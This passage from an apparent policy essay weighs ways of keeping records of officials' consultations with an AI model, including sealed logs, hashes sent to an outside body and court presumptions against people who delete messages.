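The last design would record only the advice that an official relied on. Officials would probably like it because it keeps files short and leaves out idle questions. But it has the same loophole as New York's hiring law, because each official decides what counts as relying on advice. Even an honest official would leave out important evidence. Lindqvist never relied on the model's warning about the undated photograph, because Moreno had deleted it. Under this rule, the file would omit the warning, and the exporter would have no way to learn that the model had given it.

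For major decisions, sealing the full log seems the best of these choices, because it preserves the warning that would otherwise be deleted and keeps Osei out of the newspaper. The ministry would publish the decision and Lindqvist's reasons immediately, send hashes of the sealed material to an outside body, let an inspector open a random sample each year, and release the rest after a fixed period. People whose rights are at stake would need a way to ask a judge to open a particular file sooner. This would make advisers somewhat less candid, since a judge might open a sensitive file too early.

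None of these designs captures a question typed into a private phone, so the ministry also has to discourage people from avoiding the record. British officials already expect trouble if they have no record, but ministers who delete messages have had less to fear. Parliament could let courts assume that missing messages would have hurt the person who deleted them. US federal courts can already do this when a party to a lawsuit destroys electronic evidence on purpose.
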